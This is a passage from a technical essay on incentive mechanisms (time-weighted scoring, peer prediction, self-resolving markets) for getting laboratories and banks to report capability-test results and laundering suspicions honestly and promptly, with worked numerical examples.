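4. For each reporter i, the principal also keeps a counterfactual forecast, p₋ᵢ(t), which uses everyone's reports except i's.
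5. When the truth comes out, the principal scores both forecasts at every moment and pays reporter i

payment to i = $20 million × ∫ h(t) × [S(p(t)) − S(p₋ᵢ(t))] dt

The integral runs over all times after the clock starts. Before i reports, the two forecasts are identical and i earns nothing. Afterwards, i earns the difference between them, weighted by h(t).

The paper has reporters submit a number b, and its updating formula multiplies the odds by b/(1 − b), so a strength of 4 corresponds to b = 0.8 and an uninformative report to b = 0.5. One of its propositions calls b itself the strength, which contradicts the formula. The formula is exact only for targets with two possible answers. With three or more, the principal should ask how probable the result is under each answer, multiply each answer's current probability by the corresponding number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to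 1.

Now take h(t) = e^(−t), with t in months. The weights add up to 1, and about half of the total falls in the first three weeks. Averaged over all possible results, the reporter whose test finishes in month 1 expects the following if it reports at once and the others do the same:

| Period | Share of time weight | Value of the report during the period | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 to month 2 | 0.233 | $16,600 | $3,900 |
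| Month 2 to month 3 | 0.086 | $41,000 | $3,500 |
| After month 3 | 0.050 | $62,200 | $3,100 |
| **Total** | | | **$10,500** |

If it waits until month 3, it gets only the last row, $3,100. When payment depended on order of arrival, an early reporter earned the low first-place rate forever. Here the early reporter's rate rises as the other results come in, so it has no reason to wait for them.

The sums at stake on any one occasion are larger. When all three tests come out positive, the prompt first reporter receives about $1.36 million if the model has the capability and owes about $378,000 if it does not.

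### Why honesty, promptness and effort follow

Theorem 5.1 of Schoenebeck and colleagues states that this market has an equilibrium in which every reporter is honest, reports immediately and makes the right amount of effort. It rests on these assumptions:

- The time weight h(t) is positive at every moment, and its total is finite.
- For any given effort, a reporter's signal arrives after a random delay. The chance that it has arrived by a given time rises with effort, at a diminishing rate, and depends on effort in the same way for everyone.
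- All signals are equally accurate, and their errors are independent.
- The principal knows the prior, and every reporter knows both the prior and how signals relate to the truth.
- S is strictly proper and measures what a forecast is actually worth to the principal.
- Each reporter may report only once.
- The truth comes out, but only after everyone who made an effort has received a signal.
- Reporters care only about their expected payment minus the cost of their effort.

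The equilibrium is strict, so a reporter who is the only one to depart from it does worse. It gives the highest total welfare of any plan that treats all reporters alike. No reporter expects to lose money overall in any equilibrium, because each could instead make no effort and receive nothing.

As in Conitzer's mechanism, honesty follows because reporter i cannot affect the baseline, p₋ᵢ(t). This reasoning holds at every moment, so it also holds for the weighted total.

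Waiting lowers the reporter's expected score. At any moment after the signal arrives, adding it to the forecast raises the expected score, so a reporter that delays loses that gain for the length of the delay and cannot recover it later. This remains true after the reporter has seen its own result. In the example, a reporter with a positive result in month 1 expects $36,500 if it reports promptly and $9,700 if it waits until month 3. With a negative result, it expects $3,400 if it reports promptly and $1,300 if it waits.

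The market also deters reporters from inventing early results, which would defeat a simple bonus for speed. A reporter that claims a positive result at the start, before testing anything, moves the forecast to 7.5% while still believing the probability is 2%. It expects to lose about $38,900 in the first month alone, and it has used its only report.

The argument about effort is the same as for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, with effort in place of reports. A reporter's effort cannot change what the information would be worth without its report, so a reporter that maximises its own profit also maximises total welfare, given what the others are doing. But Schoenebeck and colleagues could not apply VCG directly, because the principal never learns how much effort anyone made. Their guarantee is also weaker than VCG's, because it holds only if the other reporters follow the equilibrium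 too.

### How effort responds in simulations

Schoenebeck and colleagues compared their market with an ordinary prediction market by calculating the equilibrium effort of two identical reporters. They used h(t) = e^(−t) and random delays that average 1/(λ × effort), so a larger λ means the information is easier to get. In the first comparison, one report is worth 2 and both together are worth 3.

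In the ordinary market, effort doesn't depend on λ. Solving the model gives an effort of 0.25 for each reporter, however long the answer takes, because each cares only about beating the other. In the Marginal Value Prediction market, effort is zero if λ is below 0.5, because the result would arrive too late to justify any work. Effort rises to about 0.36 at λ = 2 and falls back to about 0.10 at λ = 100, where a little is enough to get the result quickly.

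Signal accuracy matters in a similar way. With a prior of 10%, reporters in the ordinary market work too hard when signals are very accurate. When signals are very noisy, nobody makes an effort in either market.

In a third comparison, the combined value of the two reports stays fixed, but more of it comes from the first. Reporters in the ordinary market then work harder to be first. In the new market they may work less when results are quick to obtain, because the second report soon makes the first nearly redundant. Finally, when there are many reporters whose signals all reveal the same answer, total welfare falls towards zero in the ordinary market but stays high in the new one, where the principal keeps much of it.

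These figures describe perfectly rational reporters who meet every assumption of the model. They show how large the effects could be, but they are not evidence about how laboratories or traders behave.

### Where the guarantee stops

The limit of one report per reporter is the assumption that laboratories are most likely to break, since they usually run more than one test. Azar, Ban and Mansour (2016), in *When should an expert make a prediction?*, studied an expert who may speak only once while both its own estimate and the public one keep improving. The expert earns the logarithmic score of its forecast minus that of the public forecast. With t periods left, its expected reward for speaking is

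(y − x)²/(2t) − ½[q + ln(1 − q)]

where y is the expert's estimate, x is the public estimate and q is the share of the public's uncertainty that the expert has resolved. If 100 periods remain and q is one half, an expert who agrees exactly with the public expects 0.10, and one who differs by 10 expects 0.60. So the expert waits until the two estimates are far enough apart. Better experts hold out for a larger gap, and the principal hears last from the people it most wants to hear from.

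The Marginal Value Prediction market removes this motive because it doesn't fix the reward at the moment of reporting. But a laboratory running a second test may still wait to report the first. Suppose one laboratory works alone in the running example and finishes independent tests in months 1 and 2. If it can report only once, it expects $6,100 from reporting the first result immediately and $7,800 from reporting both in month 2. If it can report each result as it arrives, it expects $11,600.

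The principal should therefore allow updates and calculate the counterfactual forecast by leaving out all of the laboratory's submissions. The arguments for honesty and promptness still hold if the other reporters give the strength of their own evidence and do not adjust it to the published forecast. If they do adjust it, the laboratory might gain by bluffing early. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) treats truthfulness as a strategic choice for an expert who can revise forecasts. Theorem 5.1 does not cover effort when reporters can update.

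Overlapping tests make the principal's formula give the wrong forecast. Suppose the second laboratory repeats the first one's test exactly, gets the same positive result in month 2 and reports a strength of 4. The formula raises the forecast from 7.5% to 24.6%, although the second result adds no information. The second laboratory knows this, and if no third result follows, it expects to lose about $78,900 by reporting a 4, so it will say nothing or claim a strength of 1. The incentives do not require independent errors, because extra information never lowers the expected score of someone who uses it correctly, as Chen and Waggoner prove. The principal should improve the formula by collecting the test logs and asking statisticians to estimate the overlap before any results arrive.

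A wrong prior distorts the reports. If the principal starts at 2% and a reporter believes the prior should have been 10%, the reporter gains by overstating its evidence to correct the forecast. It may even submit a made-up result on the first day, without having tested anything. By its own estimate, moving the forecast to 10% would be worth up to $128,000. The principal can reduce this incentive by asking all reporters for a forecast before testing begins and using the answers to set the prior.

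The truth also has to become known whether or not the model has the capability. If the principal pays only when somebody discovers that the model has it, a reporter does best by forecasting as close to 100% as it can, because it is never penalized for a false alarm. The payments also have to outweigh whatever a reporter gains from silence. In the example, a laboratory with a positive result loses $26,800 by waiting two months, so a developer that makes more than this from the delay will wait.

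Theorem 5.1 does not rule out worse equilibria, which are a particular risk when signals are complements. Suppose the month-1 test costs $8,000. It earns $10,500 if the other two laboratories also test, but only $6,100 if they don't. Each laboratory may therefore not test because it expects the others not to, even though all would gain if they all tested. Once a laboratory has a result, though, reporting it promptly and honestly still pays even if the others never report.

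### Choosing the time weight

The simplest choice is to set h(t) to the probability that the principal will have to act at time t. Schoenebeck and colleagues note that h(t) = ηe^(−ηt) fits a decision that is equally likely to come on any day, given that it has not come already. A principal who faces several decisions can add their weights, scaling each by its stakes. The weight can also rise over time, peaking in month 5 if the decision will probably come then. Reporters still have a reason to report in month 1 as long as there is some weight between months 1 and 5.

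That condition fails if the principal puts all the weight on one date. Suppose a release committee will meet on the first day of month 4, and only the forecast on that day counts. A report filed the evening before earns as much as one filed in month 1. A principal who wants earlier warning should give every earlier day some weight, even if no decision is due that day.

If the weight falls steeply, reporters lose a larger share of their expected payment by waiting, but slow, thorough tests also pay little. With h(t) = e^(−t), waiting from month 1 to month 3 costs the first reporter 70% of its expected payment, and a reporter whose test takes three months expects only $3,100. If the average decision comes after six months instead of one, waiting costs only 15%, and the slow tester expects $37,700. The dollar cost of waiting falls only slightly, from about $7,400 to $6,700, while the total expected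 payment to all three reporters rises from about $20,200 to $124,300. The principal should use the dollar figure when comparing the scheme with a reporter's outside interests.

The weight also limits the profit from last-minute information. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) describes traders close to the source who learn the outcome just before everyone else and make a guaranteed profit. The simplest remedy it gives is to close the market shortly before the announcement. With h(t) = e^(−t), someone who learns a verification panel's verdict just before it appears in month 12 can earn at most about $120.

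### Reading the dates of reports

The principal cannot see when a laboratory gets its results, so one late report does not prove that the laboratory withheld them. Patterns across many reports are better evidence, especially if the principal knows when each laboratory got access to the model and roughly how long its tests take.

| Pattern | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports bunch just before a deadline | Too little time weight before the deadline, or payment by order of arrival with complementary signals | Calculate what a typical reporter would lose by waiting a month |
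| Several laboratories report the same finding within hours of getting access | A race to be first | Compare their spending with the value of having the answer a day earlier |
| Strong claims arrive before any test could have finished | The reporters think the prior is wrong | Ask for forecasts before testing starts |
| One laboratory reports and others that ran similar tests stay silent | The formula counts overlapping evidence twice | Compare the test methods and recalculate the forecast |
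| Each laboratory sends one long report covering several tests | The limit of one report | Allow updates and see whether first reports come earlier |
| Positive results take longer to arrive than negative ones from the same test | Reporters gain from delaying bad news | Compare the dates in the test logs with the dates of the reports |
| Only quick tests appear | The time weight falls too steeply | Ask which tests the laboratories rejected, and why |
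| Nobody reports, although the tests would pay if everyone ran them | Each laboratory expects the others to stay out | Ask for joint commitments before testing starts |

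## Score reports when the truth will never be known

The Marginal Value Prediction market pays reporters only after somebody has established whether the model has the capability, and sometimes nobody ever does. A positive report can even prevent the evidence that would confirm it from appearing, because if the developer withdraws the model in response, the harm the report warned of never happens. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, mention other cases, such as when only private owners see how often a product breaks down, or when the outcome comes too late to motivate anyone now. In all these cases, the principal can only compare the reports with each other.

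### Predict the other laboratory's report

Paying reporters for agreeing fails when the thing they look for is rare. In the running example, one laboratory's positive result raises the probability of the capability from 2% to 7.5%. The chance that a second laboratory also gets a positive result is then 0.075 × 0.8 + 0.925 × 0.2, or 24.5%. If the first laboratory is paid for matching the second, it would report a negative result, which matches 75.5% of the time.

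Miller and colleagues' solution, called peer prediction, scores a forecast of the second report instead. The first laboratory reports only its result, and the principal uses it to calculate the probability that the second laboratory will report a positive. That probability is 24.5% after a positive result and 20.3% after a negative one, and the principal scores it against the second laboratory's actual report. Under the quadratic score, a laboratory with a positive result expects to score 0.8149 if it reports truthfully and 0.8131 if it claims a negative result. At $20 million a point, lying lowers its expected payment by about $35,700. A laboratory with a negative result expects to lose the same amount by claiming a positive one.

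The proof is the same as for proper scoring rules, with the other report in place of the truth. It requires the second laboratory to be honest and each possible result to imply a different forecast of the second report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a failed scheme for eliciting honest grades that did not meet the second condition, because it scored each grader against a number constructed to be independent of what that grader had seen. Under such a scheme, a grader does at least as well by always giving the same grade, so the scheme cannot reward honesty.

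Scoring a report against another laboratory's report gives a weaker incentive for honesty than scoring it against the truth. If the truth came out, the same lie would cost about $99,100. The incentive falls to 36% of that because a one-point change in the probability that the model has the capability changes the chance of a positive second test by only 0.6 points, and the quadratic score squares the difference. The principal can restore the incentive by raising the payment from $20 million to about $56 million a point. Miller and colleagues use a similar scaling to cover the cost of running a test.

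### Everyone can say "we found nothing"

Now suppose both laboratories report a negative result whatever their tests show. Each scores 1 − 0.203², or 0.959, every time. Honest laboratories average 0.833, because their results often differ. So each laboratory earns about $2.5 million more this way than it would if both were honest. A laboratory that reports a positive result while the other still reports a negative one loses about $379,000.

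Always reporting a negative result is an uninformative equilibrium, in which the reports do not depend on the evidence. Always reporting a positive result is another, though it yields only 0.430. For capability tests, the negative equilibrium is the greater danger because a developer that wants to release its model already prefers a negative result.

The example in Miller and colleagues' paper has the same weakness. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rater gets a favourable impression 85% of the time from a good product and 45% of the time from a bad one. Under the logarithmic rule, a rater with an unfavourable impression expects a score of −0.69 from reporting it and −0.75 from lying. Honest raters average about −0.63 over both impressions, but each rater would get −0.34 if everyone always reported a favourable impression.

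*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that adjusting the scheme, partly through the choice of scoring rule, can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. With only two reporters and two possible results, the choice of payments alone is not enough. Any payment that makes honesty optimal must penalise disagreement on balance, and honest reporters sometimes disagree, so at least one of the two unanimous answers always pays more than honesty.

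With a third laboratory, the principal could deduct $8 million from each laboratory whenever the other two give the same answer. No laboratory can affect its own deduction, so the deduction doesn't change its reasons to be honest. Honest laboratories would face the deduction only 68% of the time, while laboratories that always agreed would face it every time. In the example, this difference is just enough to make honesty pay more than a unanimous "negative". A fixed fee could make up for the lower payments.

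### Compare reports across many targets

If the same laboratories test many models, the principal can see how often they would agree by chance. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying a reporter 1 if its report matches another reporter's on the same target, and subtracting 1 if it matches that reporter's report on an unrelated target. If all reporters give the same answer on every target, each one gains 1 and loses 1 every time, and so earns nothing.

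At $1 million a match, each laboratory in the running example expects to earn about $14,100 per model by reporting honestly and nothing if all the laboratories report "negative". Reporting a positive result makes a match 3.3 percentage points more likely than it would be by chance, and hiding the result makes a match less likely by the same amount.

Mutual-information mechanisms generalise this idea. Mutual information measures how much one set of reports reveals about another. It is zero if either set never varies, and a reporter cannot raise it by scrambling its own results or merging different ones. Kong's determinant mechanism uses a simple version with four targets, split into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if both reporters rate the same target high and the other low, −1 if each rates one high and one low but in opposite order, and 0 otherwise. The payment is the product of the two scores.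 As long as the other reporter uses the same strategy for all four targets, honesty is optimal whatever that strategy is.

In the running example, though, positive results are so rare that less than 1.5% of batches would lead to any payment. The payment also stays the same if reporters swap every "high" and "low", so the reports can be informative and still mean the opposite of what the principal thinks. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, note that no mechanism can rule this out without knowing something about the reporters' information in advance.

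These mechanisms assume that the targets are similar and independent, that reporters use the same strategy on each one, and that reports agree only because of the quality the principal wants to measure. Collusion violates the last assumption. Suppose the laboratories agree to report a positive result whenever a model's name has an even number of letters. If half of the names do, each laboratory earns $500,000 per model under the 2013 mechanism, about 35 times what it would earn by reporting honestly. Reporters can coordinate like this without meeting if some irrelevant feature, such as the size of the model, is obvious enough.

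A shared error has the same effect without any dishonesty. If both laboratories run an identical test and always make the same mistakes, each earns about $334,000 per model, 24 times what it would earn with independent tests. The second of two identical reports earns nothing if the truth comes out, but it earns more than an independent report when the truth is never known, so laboratories have a reason to copy each other's methods. The principal should therefore assign different methods to different laboratories before testing starts.

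### When evidence does not fit two boxes

A test log contains much more than "positive" or "negative". In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) studied reporters who each see a number but can report only "high" or "low". Each number is the true quality, which follows a bell curve centred on 0, plus an individual error of the same typical size. The principal asks reporters to say "high" whenever their number exceeds 0.1.

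Under payment for agreement, someone who sees 0.11 should report "high" but thinks there is only a 48% chance that another reporter will do so, so they report "low". Others then need to see a higher number before they expect agreement on "high". The cut-off rises to, say, 0.13 and then 0.16, until everyone always reports "low". Only a cut-off of exactly 0 avoids this, and even then the smallest error starts the same process.

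The 2013 mechanism does better, because the cut-off returns to 0 from any finite starting point. But the principal cannot choose the cut-off, and with a cut-off of 0, half of all reports will be "high", even if the principal wants "high" to mean that a model is among the most dangerous 5%. Frongillo and colleagues found the same limitation in the determinant mechanism and in the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks each reporter to predict how often others will report "high". When the researchers made the bell curve lopsided, the cut-off moved towards the longer tail.

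Their remedy is to ask for more categories than the principal needs. Reporters choose low, medium or high, and the principal decides afterwards which of these count as alarming. In the bell-curve model, this gives the principal a wider choice of cut-offs that reporters will stick to.

### Let the last forecast stand in for the truth

Peer prediction collects separate results but does not by itself produce a shared forecast. A market scoring rule does, but it needs the truth to settle the payments. Miller and colleagues considered scoring each report against the next one. Honesty can then break down, starting with the last reporter, who has no later report to be scored against and so no reason to be honest. That removes the previous reporter's reason to be honest, and so on back through the sequence. They suggest keeping the last three reports secret until all three are in, and scoring them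 against each other.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) deals with the end of the chain by making it unpredictable.

1. The principal announces a starting forecast, a closing probability α, a number k and a flat fee.
2. Reporters take turns. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with its own signal and states a new forecast.
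3. After every forecast, a random draw closes the market with probability α.
4. The final forecast, r, becomes the reference. The last k reporters receive the flat fee.
5. Every earlier reporter receives a payment for moving the forecast from q₀ to q:

payment = stake × {r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)]}

This is the cross-entropy market scoring rule. It pays what the logarithmic score would pay on average if the target were true with probability r. Suppose the stake is $20 million and the first reporter moves the forecast from 2% to 7.5%. The reporter receives about $14.5 million if the market closes at 56.6% and owes about $1 million if it closes at 0.5%.

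To pay an average of T reporters by score, the principal sets α, the probability that the market closes after each report, to 1/(T + k). With T = 20 and k = 6, α is 3.8%. Every reporter then has a 21% chance of being among the last six, whatever its turn, and cannot tell, when it reports, whether its forecast will affect its pay.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under these conditions:

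- All reporters are rational, care only about their average payment and know this about each other.
- They agree on the starting probability and on how signals relate to the target.
- Different signals lead to different forecasts, so later reporters can work out what earlier ones saw.
- The signals' errors are independent.
- Every signal carries at least some minimum amount of information, and no result is too close to impossible.
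- At least k more reporters come between a reporter and the end of the market, counting the last one.

Here too, reporters can settle on a forecast that has nothing to do with the evidence. If everyone repeats the first reporter's number, only the first earns anything, because the others don't improve on the previous forecast. This makes the equilibrium unattractive to reporters who act separately. But a cartel could have its first reporter announce 99% and the rest repeat it, then share the first reporter's earnings, which are about $76 million in the running example.

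If the principal scores each report against the one made a fixed even number of turns later, reporters can alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents this and limits the principal's losses.

### Why the reference needs information of its own

The reference sees the earlier forecasts, so a reporter can try to change the answer that the principal will score it against. Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme case. The market starts at 50%, and the first reporter's evidence implies 49%. The second reporter has almost no information and will believe whatever the first says. If the first reports 49%, its score is −0.693. If it claims 99%, the second agrees and the score rises to −0.055, because matching forecasts score higher when they are more confident.

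Later evidence removes this advantage by pulling the reference back towards the truth. In the running example, suppose the first laboratory gets a negative result, which implies 0.5%, but claims a positive one. Its gain from lying depends on how many independent, honest tests follow:

| Later tests | Final forecast the liar expects | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | $501,000 |
| 2 | 5.2% | $108,000 |
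| 3 | 4.1% | −$186,000 |
| 6 | 2.2% | −$726,000 |

So three later tests are enough here. The three laboratories in the running example could not run this market on their own, because even the first is followed by only two others.

Srinivasan and colleagues also give a general formula for the number of later signals that makes honesty strictly best:

k > ln{ln(A) × (A − 1/A) / [8 × (τη(1 − η))²]} / [−ln(1 − δ)], with A = (1 − η)/η

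Here η is the lowest probability of any result, which is 0.2 in the example. The overlap between results with and without the capability is 1 − δ, which is √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.8. The quantity τ is the gap between the logarithms of the two closest evidence strengths, here ln 4 − ln ¼, or 2.77. The formula gives 5.4, so k would be 6.

This number is not safe when the starting forecast is very close to 0% or 100%, although the paper presents it as safe for any starting forecast. Suppose three negative reports have lowered the forecast to 0.03%. A fourth laboratory with a negative result then gains about $3,000 by claiming a positive one, even with six honest tests to come. A seventh makes the lie unprofitable. The proof treats the forecast as if it stayed between η and 1 − η, which here means between 20% and 80%. A designer who expects extreme forecasts should calculate the gain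 from each possible lie directly, as in the table.

The principal can also supply the information by putting k people it trusts at the end of the market, or by running two separate markets and scoring each against the other. Reporters in separate markets can't influence the reference they are scored against, but they have some reason to move their forecasts towards the starting probability. Each market also contains only half the information.

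### Does promptness survive?

In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, each reporter acts once, at a fixed turn, so the theorem doesn't cover reporters who can wait. Waiting would carry some risk, because any report by someone else might close the market. But a laboratory that knows its rivals are months away from a result could withhold its own for months and lose nothing.

The time-weighted payment solves this problem when the truth comes out. A natural idea is to keep that payment and replace the truth with the reference forecast r. Under the quadratic score, reporter i would receive

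$20 million × ∫ h(t) × {[p₋ᵢ(t) − r]² − [p(t) − r]²} dt

where p(t) and p₋ᵢ(t) are again the forecasts with and without i's report. Schoenebeck and colleagues' theorem requires the truth to come out, and Srinivasan and colleagues' covers only fixed turns, so neither applies to this combination. The results below are the author's calculations for the running example, with h(t) = e^(−t).

If everyone is honest and r uses all the reports, r is the correct probability given everything reported. Scoring against r then gives the same average payment as scoring against the truth, so an honest reporter loses as much by waiting as before.

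**Influencing the reference.** The scheme can fail if a laboratory can influence the reference used to score it. Suppose the reference is the forecast after all three laboratories have reported. A laboratory that invents a positive result on the first day, without running a test, expects to earn about $28,300. If it were scored against the truth instead, it would expect to lose about $70,400. A laboratory that gets a negative result in month 1 expects $3,400 from reporting it and $10,000 from claiming a positive one.

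The reason is easy to see for an invented report. Let D be the amount by which it moves the forecast, and let s be the share of that movement that the reporter expects to survive in r. The reporter's expected payment at that moment, in points, is

D² × (2s − 1)

An invented report therefore raises the reporter's score if more than half of its effect survives (s > 1/2). If the truth is revealed, s is 0 and the reporter loses D². If the reference only repeats the reports, s is 1 and the reporter gains D².

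The principal can lower s by appointing a trusted panel to run its own tests after the last report. In the example, one panel test is too few, since the invented report still earns about $4,000. With two tests, the invented report loses about $13,500, and the laboratory with a negative result loses about $20,100 by lying. A late reporter has fewer tests between itself and the reference, so the panel must run enough tests for the last report it will judge. If that report can move the forecast from 2% to 7.5%, the panel needs four tests.

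Even then, the principal should not let reporters state any strength of evidence they like. A slight exaggeration lowers the reporter's score by only the square of its size but moves the reference in the reporter's favour roughly in proportion to its size, so some exaggeration always benefits the reporter. The principal should fix a short list of possible results, and the strength of evidence each one carries, before testing starts.

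If the other reporters are honest, an honest report still earns more on average than reporting nothing. But if they and the reference all stick to 2% regardless of the evidence, anyone who moves the forecast loses money, and reporting nothing becomes an equilibrium. A panel that the principal trusts to use the evidence removes this equilibrium.

The panel can discourage honest reports if it shares a blind spot with the other testers. Suppose a laboratory discovers a new prompting technique and is now 90% sure that the model has the capability. If the panel uses only the old technique, disregards the report and settles on 0.5%, the laboratory could lose up to $16 million for being right, so it would do better to say nothing. The panel should therefore receive the full method along with each result and try to reproduce it, especially for the discoveries that a principal would least like to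 miss.

### When the same reporters return

Reporters who take part repeatedly can learn which answers pay. Srinivasan and colleagues note that earlier work on sequential peer prediction, including a 2022 paper by Feng, Yu and Chen on learning agents, focuses on how reporters learn over time. In a 2016 study that Frongillo and colleagues discuss, Shnayder and colleagues let a population of reporters gradually shift between reporting honestly, always reporting "high" and always reporting "low", according to which was earning more. Honesty was fragile when reporters were paid for agreeing and more robust under multi-task mechanisms. A truthful equilibrium is therefore of limited use if small departures from it grow.

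The principal can learn too. To use peer prediction, the principal needs to know how one laboratory's result changes the odds of another's, which depends on their error rates. Han and colleagues give an example of what can happen when the principal gets these rates wrong. Two people label pictures as cats or tigers, each is right 90% of the time, and looking at a picture takes effort equivalent to a payment of 0.1. The smallest payments that work are 5/32 for agreement and −5/32 for disagreement. If the two are right only 80% of the time, an honest person earns about 0.056 on average, which is too little to make looking worthwhile. Paying 1 and −1 instead works for any accuracy above about 66%, but costs the principal far more.

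Han and colleagues' mechanism starts with generous payments and reduces them as it learns. In a warm-up phase, an outside expert supplies the true answers, and the principal pays people for getting them right. The mechanism then estimates how each person's reports relate to another's, and adds a safety margin large enough to keep honesty optimal despite estimation error. It repeats the estimation in rounds that double in length, and the margin shrinks each time. After T tasks with N people, the total overpayment grows roughly in proportion to N√T, and they prove that no mechanism that reliably keeps people honest can do much better.

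This approach suits capability testing poorly. In a simulation with one million tasks, the warm-up phase used about 100,000 of them, far more than the number of AI models anyone will ever test in depth. The theory also assumes that people have constant error rates and care only about their next payment. A laboratory that thinks ahead might misreport early to influence later payments.

The warm-up payment would also fail in the running example. A laboratory with a positive result still thinks there is a 92.5% chance that the capability is absent, so if it is paid for matching the truth, it reports a negative result. Han and colleagues' condition excludes this case, because it would require a positive result to be at least 49 times as likely with the capability as without it, and here it is only 4 times as likely. The principal should use a proper scoring rule in the warm-up instead.

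### What people do in practice

The evidence on human behaviour is thin. Srinivasan and colleagues cite three studies, from 2014, 2020 and 2021, and describe the results as mixed. Success depended on details such as whether uninformative equilibria existed and how much effort participants made. When Srinivasan and colleagues published their own market, nobody had tested it on people. Han and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which they programmed every participant to be honest, then checked whether anyone could have profited by lying. They found no profitable lies, but this tests the calculations rather than how people respond to them.

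Miller and colleagues mention a 1989 experiment in which participants learned, with training and feedback, that honesty was their best response under a proper scoring rule. They also describe a lack of effort on Slashdot, a news site that gave users points for rating comments. Staff noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments.

A principal should therefore first try a scheme on targets whose truth it already knows. For capability tests, it could give laboratories some models in which it has planted or removed a capability, without identifying them. Comparing the reports with the known answers would show whether laboratories report honestly, drift towards "we found nothing" or share the same mistakes. If the laboratories cannot tell these models from the others, the principal can keep including a few and score the reports on them against the truth.

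## Allow for the costs that a report brings on its reporter

The payments described so far keep reporters honest and prompt if the reporters care about nothing else. But some reporters lose money when the principal believes them. A bank that reports a suspicious customer may have to pay for an investigation, and the customer may move to a bank that asks fewer questions.

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) presents a mechanism for banks that look for money laundering. Each bank sees only part of a chain of transfers, so banks that pool their information can spot chains that none would notice alone. Each bank trains a detection model on its own data and sends the model's parameters, rather than customer records, to a coordinator, which averages them into a shared model. The parameters determine the probability of laundering that the bank assigns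 to each transfer, and Ni and colleagues treat these probabilities as the bank's report.

Honest reports cost a bank money in two ways. It pays for the investigations that follow (the compliance cost), and its parameters reveal something about its customers to competitors (the leakage cost). Every bank benefits from better detection but pays its own costs, so each can gain by understating its suspicions and relying on the others.

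### Credit for early suspicion

Ni and colleagues call their scheme temporal value assignment. When the truth about a transfer comes out in period T, the bank's credit rises by

Σ γ^(T − t) × C × S(q_t, y), summed over all periods t before T

Here q_t is the probability the bank gave in period t, y is 1 if the transfer was illicit and 0 if not, C is the value of stopping the transfer, S is a proper scoring rule, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The main version uses the quadratic score, which runs from 0 to 1. Credit takes the form of lower regulatory penalties and better access to the shared model, not cash, so it is worth less to a bank with few penalties to reduce.

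Ni and colleagues intend the formula to reward early warnings, but its discount gives earlier predictions less weight. If γ is 0.9 and the truth comes out in month 10, a prediction has a weight of 0.9 in month 9 and 0.39 in month 1. An early reporter still earns more, because it collects credit for more months. Suppose a bank is 70% sure from month 1 that a transfer is illicit, and C is $100,000. Its expected score is 0.79 a month, so it expects about $436,000 in credit if it reports from month 1 and $193,000 if it waits until month 7.

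This depends on the score being positive. Ni and colleagues describe the logarithmic score as an equivalent alternative, but that score is never above zero, so each extra month of reporting would reduce the bank's credit and the bank would do better to wait. Even under the quadratic score, a bank can file a routine number and collect credit for months in which it knew nothing. The principal can fix both problems by subtracting the score of a standard forecast, such as the share of all transfers that are illicit. A bank then earns credit only for improving on that forecast, and earns it for longer if it reports sooner. A principal who wants early months to count more can also run the discount forwards from the date of the transfer, which the bank's records show.

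Ni and colleagues introduce the formula as a credit that a bank receives when someone confirms that a transfer was illicit, but it also needs a rule for transfers that turn out to be legitimate. If a bank's score were zero whenever a transfer proved legitimate, it would lose nothing by raising a false alarm, so it would claim to be certain that transfers were illicit. The proof that banks report honestly assumes that both outcomes are scored, so the principal must score both.

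That is hard if nobody examines a transfer unless a bank flags it. Suppose the authorities check only transfers that a bank rates at 50% or more. A bank that thinks a transfer is 20% likely to be illicit earns nothing for saying so, because nobody checks the transfer, but it earns 0.75 a month for saying 50%. The authorities can also check a random sample of the other transfers. If they check one in 50, they should pay 50 times the usual credit for each transfer sampled. This restores the incentive to be honest but makes the payments rare and large.

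### When honesty pays for a bank

Theorem 1 of Ni and colleagues states that honest reporting is an equilibrium, at least approximately, if every bank satisfies

V₀ / (1 − γ) × (share of transfers that are illicit) > c + κ × I

V₀ is the value of detecting an illicit transfer at once, c is the bank's cost per investigation, I measures how much its parameters reveal about its data, and κ is what each unit of that leakage costs. The theorem names only three of the following assumptions, but the proof uses all five:

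- Whether the truth about a transfer comes out does not depend on the bank's own report.
- The value of detection shrinks by the factor γ each period.
- Investigations depend on the pooled reports of all the banks.
- The leakage cost is κ × I.
- No bank has a large share of the pooled report, and the number of investigations changes smoothly with it.

The result depends mostly on the assumptions about pooling. Ni and colleagues give an example in which a bank believes that three transfers are 60%, 70% and 80% likely to be illicit, but reports four-fifths of each figure. It loses credit equal to the sum of the squared differences, 0.12² + 0.14² + 0.16², or 0.0596 points. (The October 2026 version prints 0.033.) At $100,000 a point, the bank loses $5,960.

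Suppose an investigation costs the bank $40,000 and the chance of an investigation equals the average probability that the banks report. In a group of ten, the bank's understatement lowers that average by a tenth of the amount understated. This saves the bank $1,680 over the three transfers, which is too little to make this lie pay. If the bank's own report alone determined that chance, the bank would save $16,800, and lying would pay well.

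Smaller lies pay even in the group of ten. If raising the reported probability from 0 to 1 costs the bank L in expected investigations, and a point of score is worth K, the bank does best to report

r = q − L / (2K)

where q is its true belief. L is $4,000 in a group of ten, so a bank that believes 70% reports 68%. With a hundred banks it reports 69.8%, and if its own report alone counts, it reports 50%. Ni and colleagues therefore claim exact honesty only as the group becomes very large, or if banks must choose from a coarse list of probabilities. The list works only for beliefs that are on it. If banks must round to the nearest 10%, a bank in the group of ten that believes 66% should say 70% but will say 60%.

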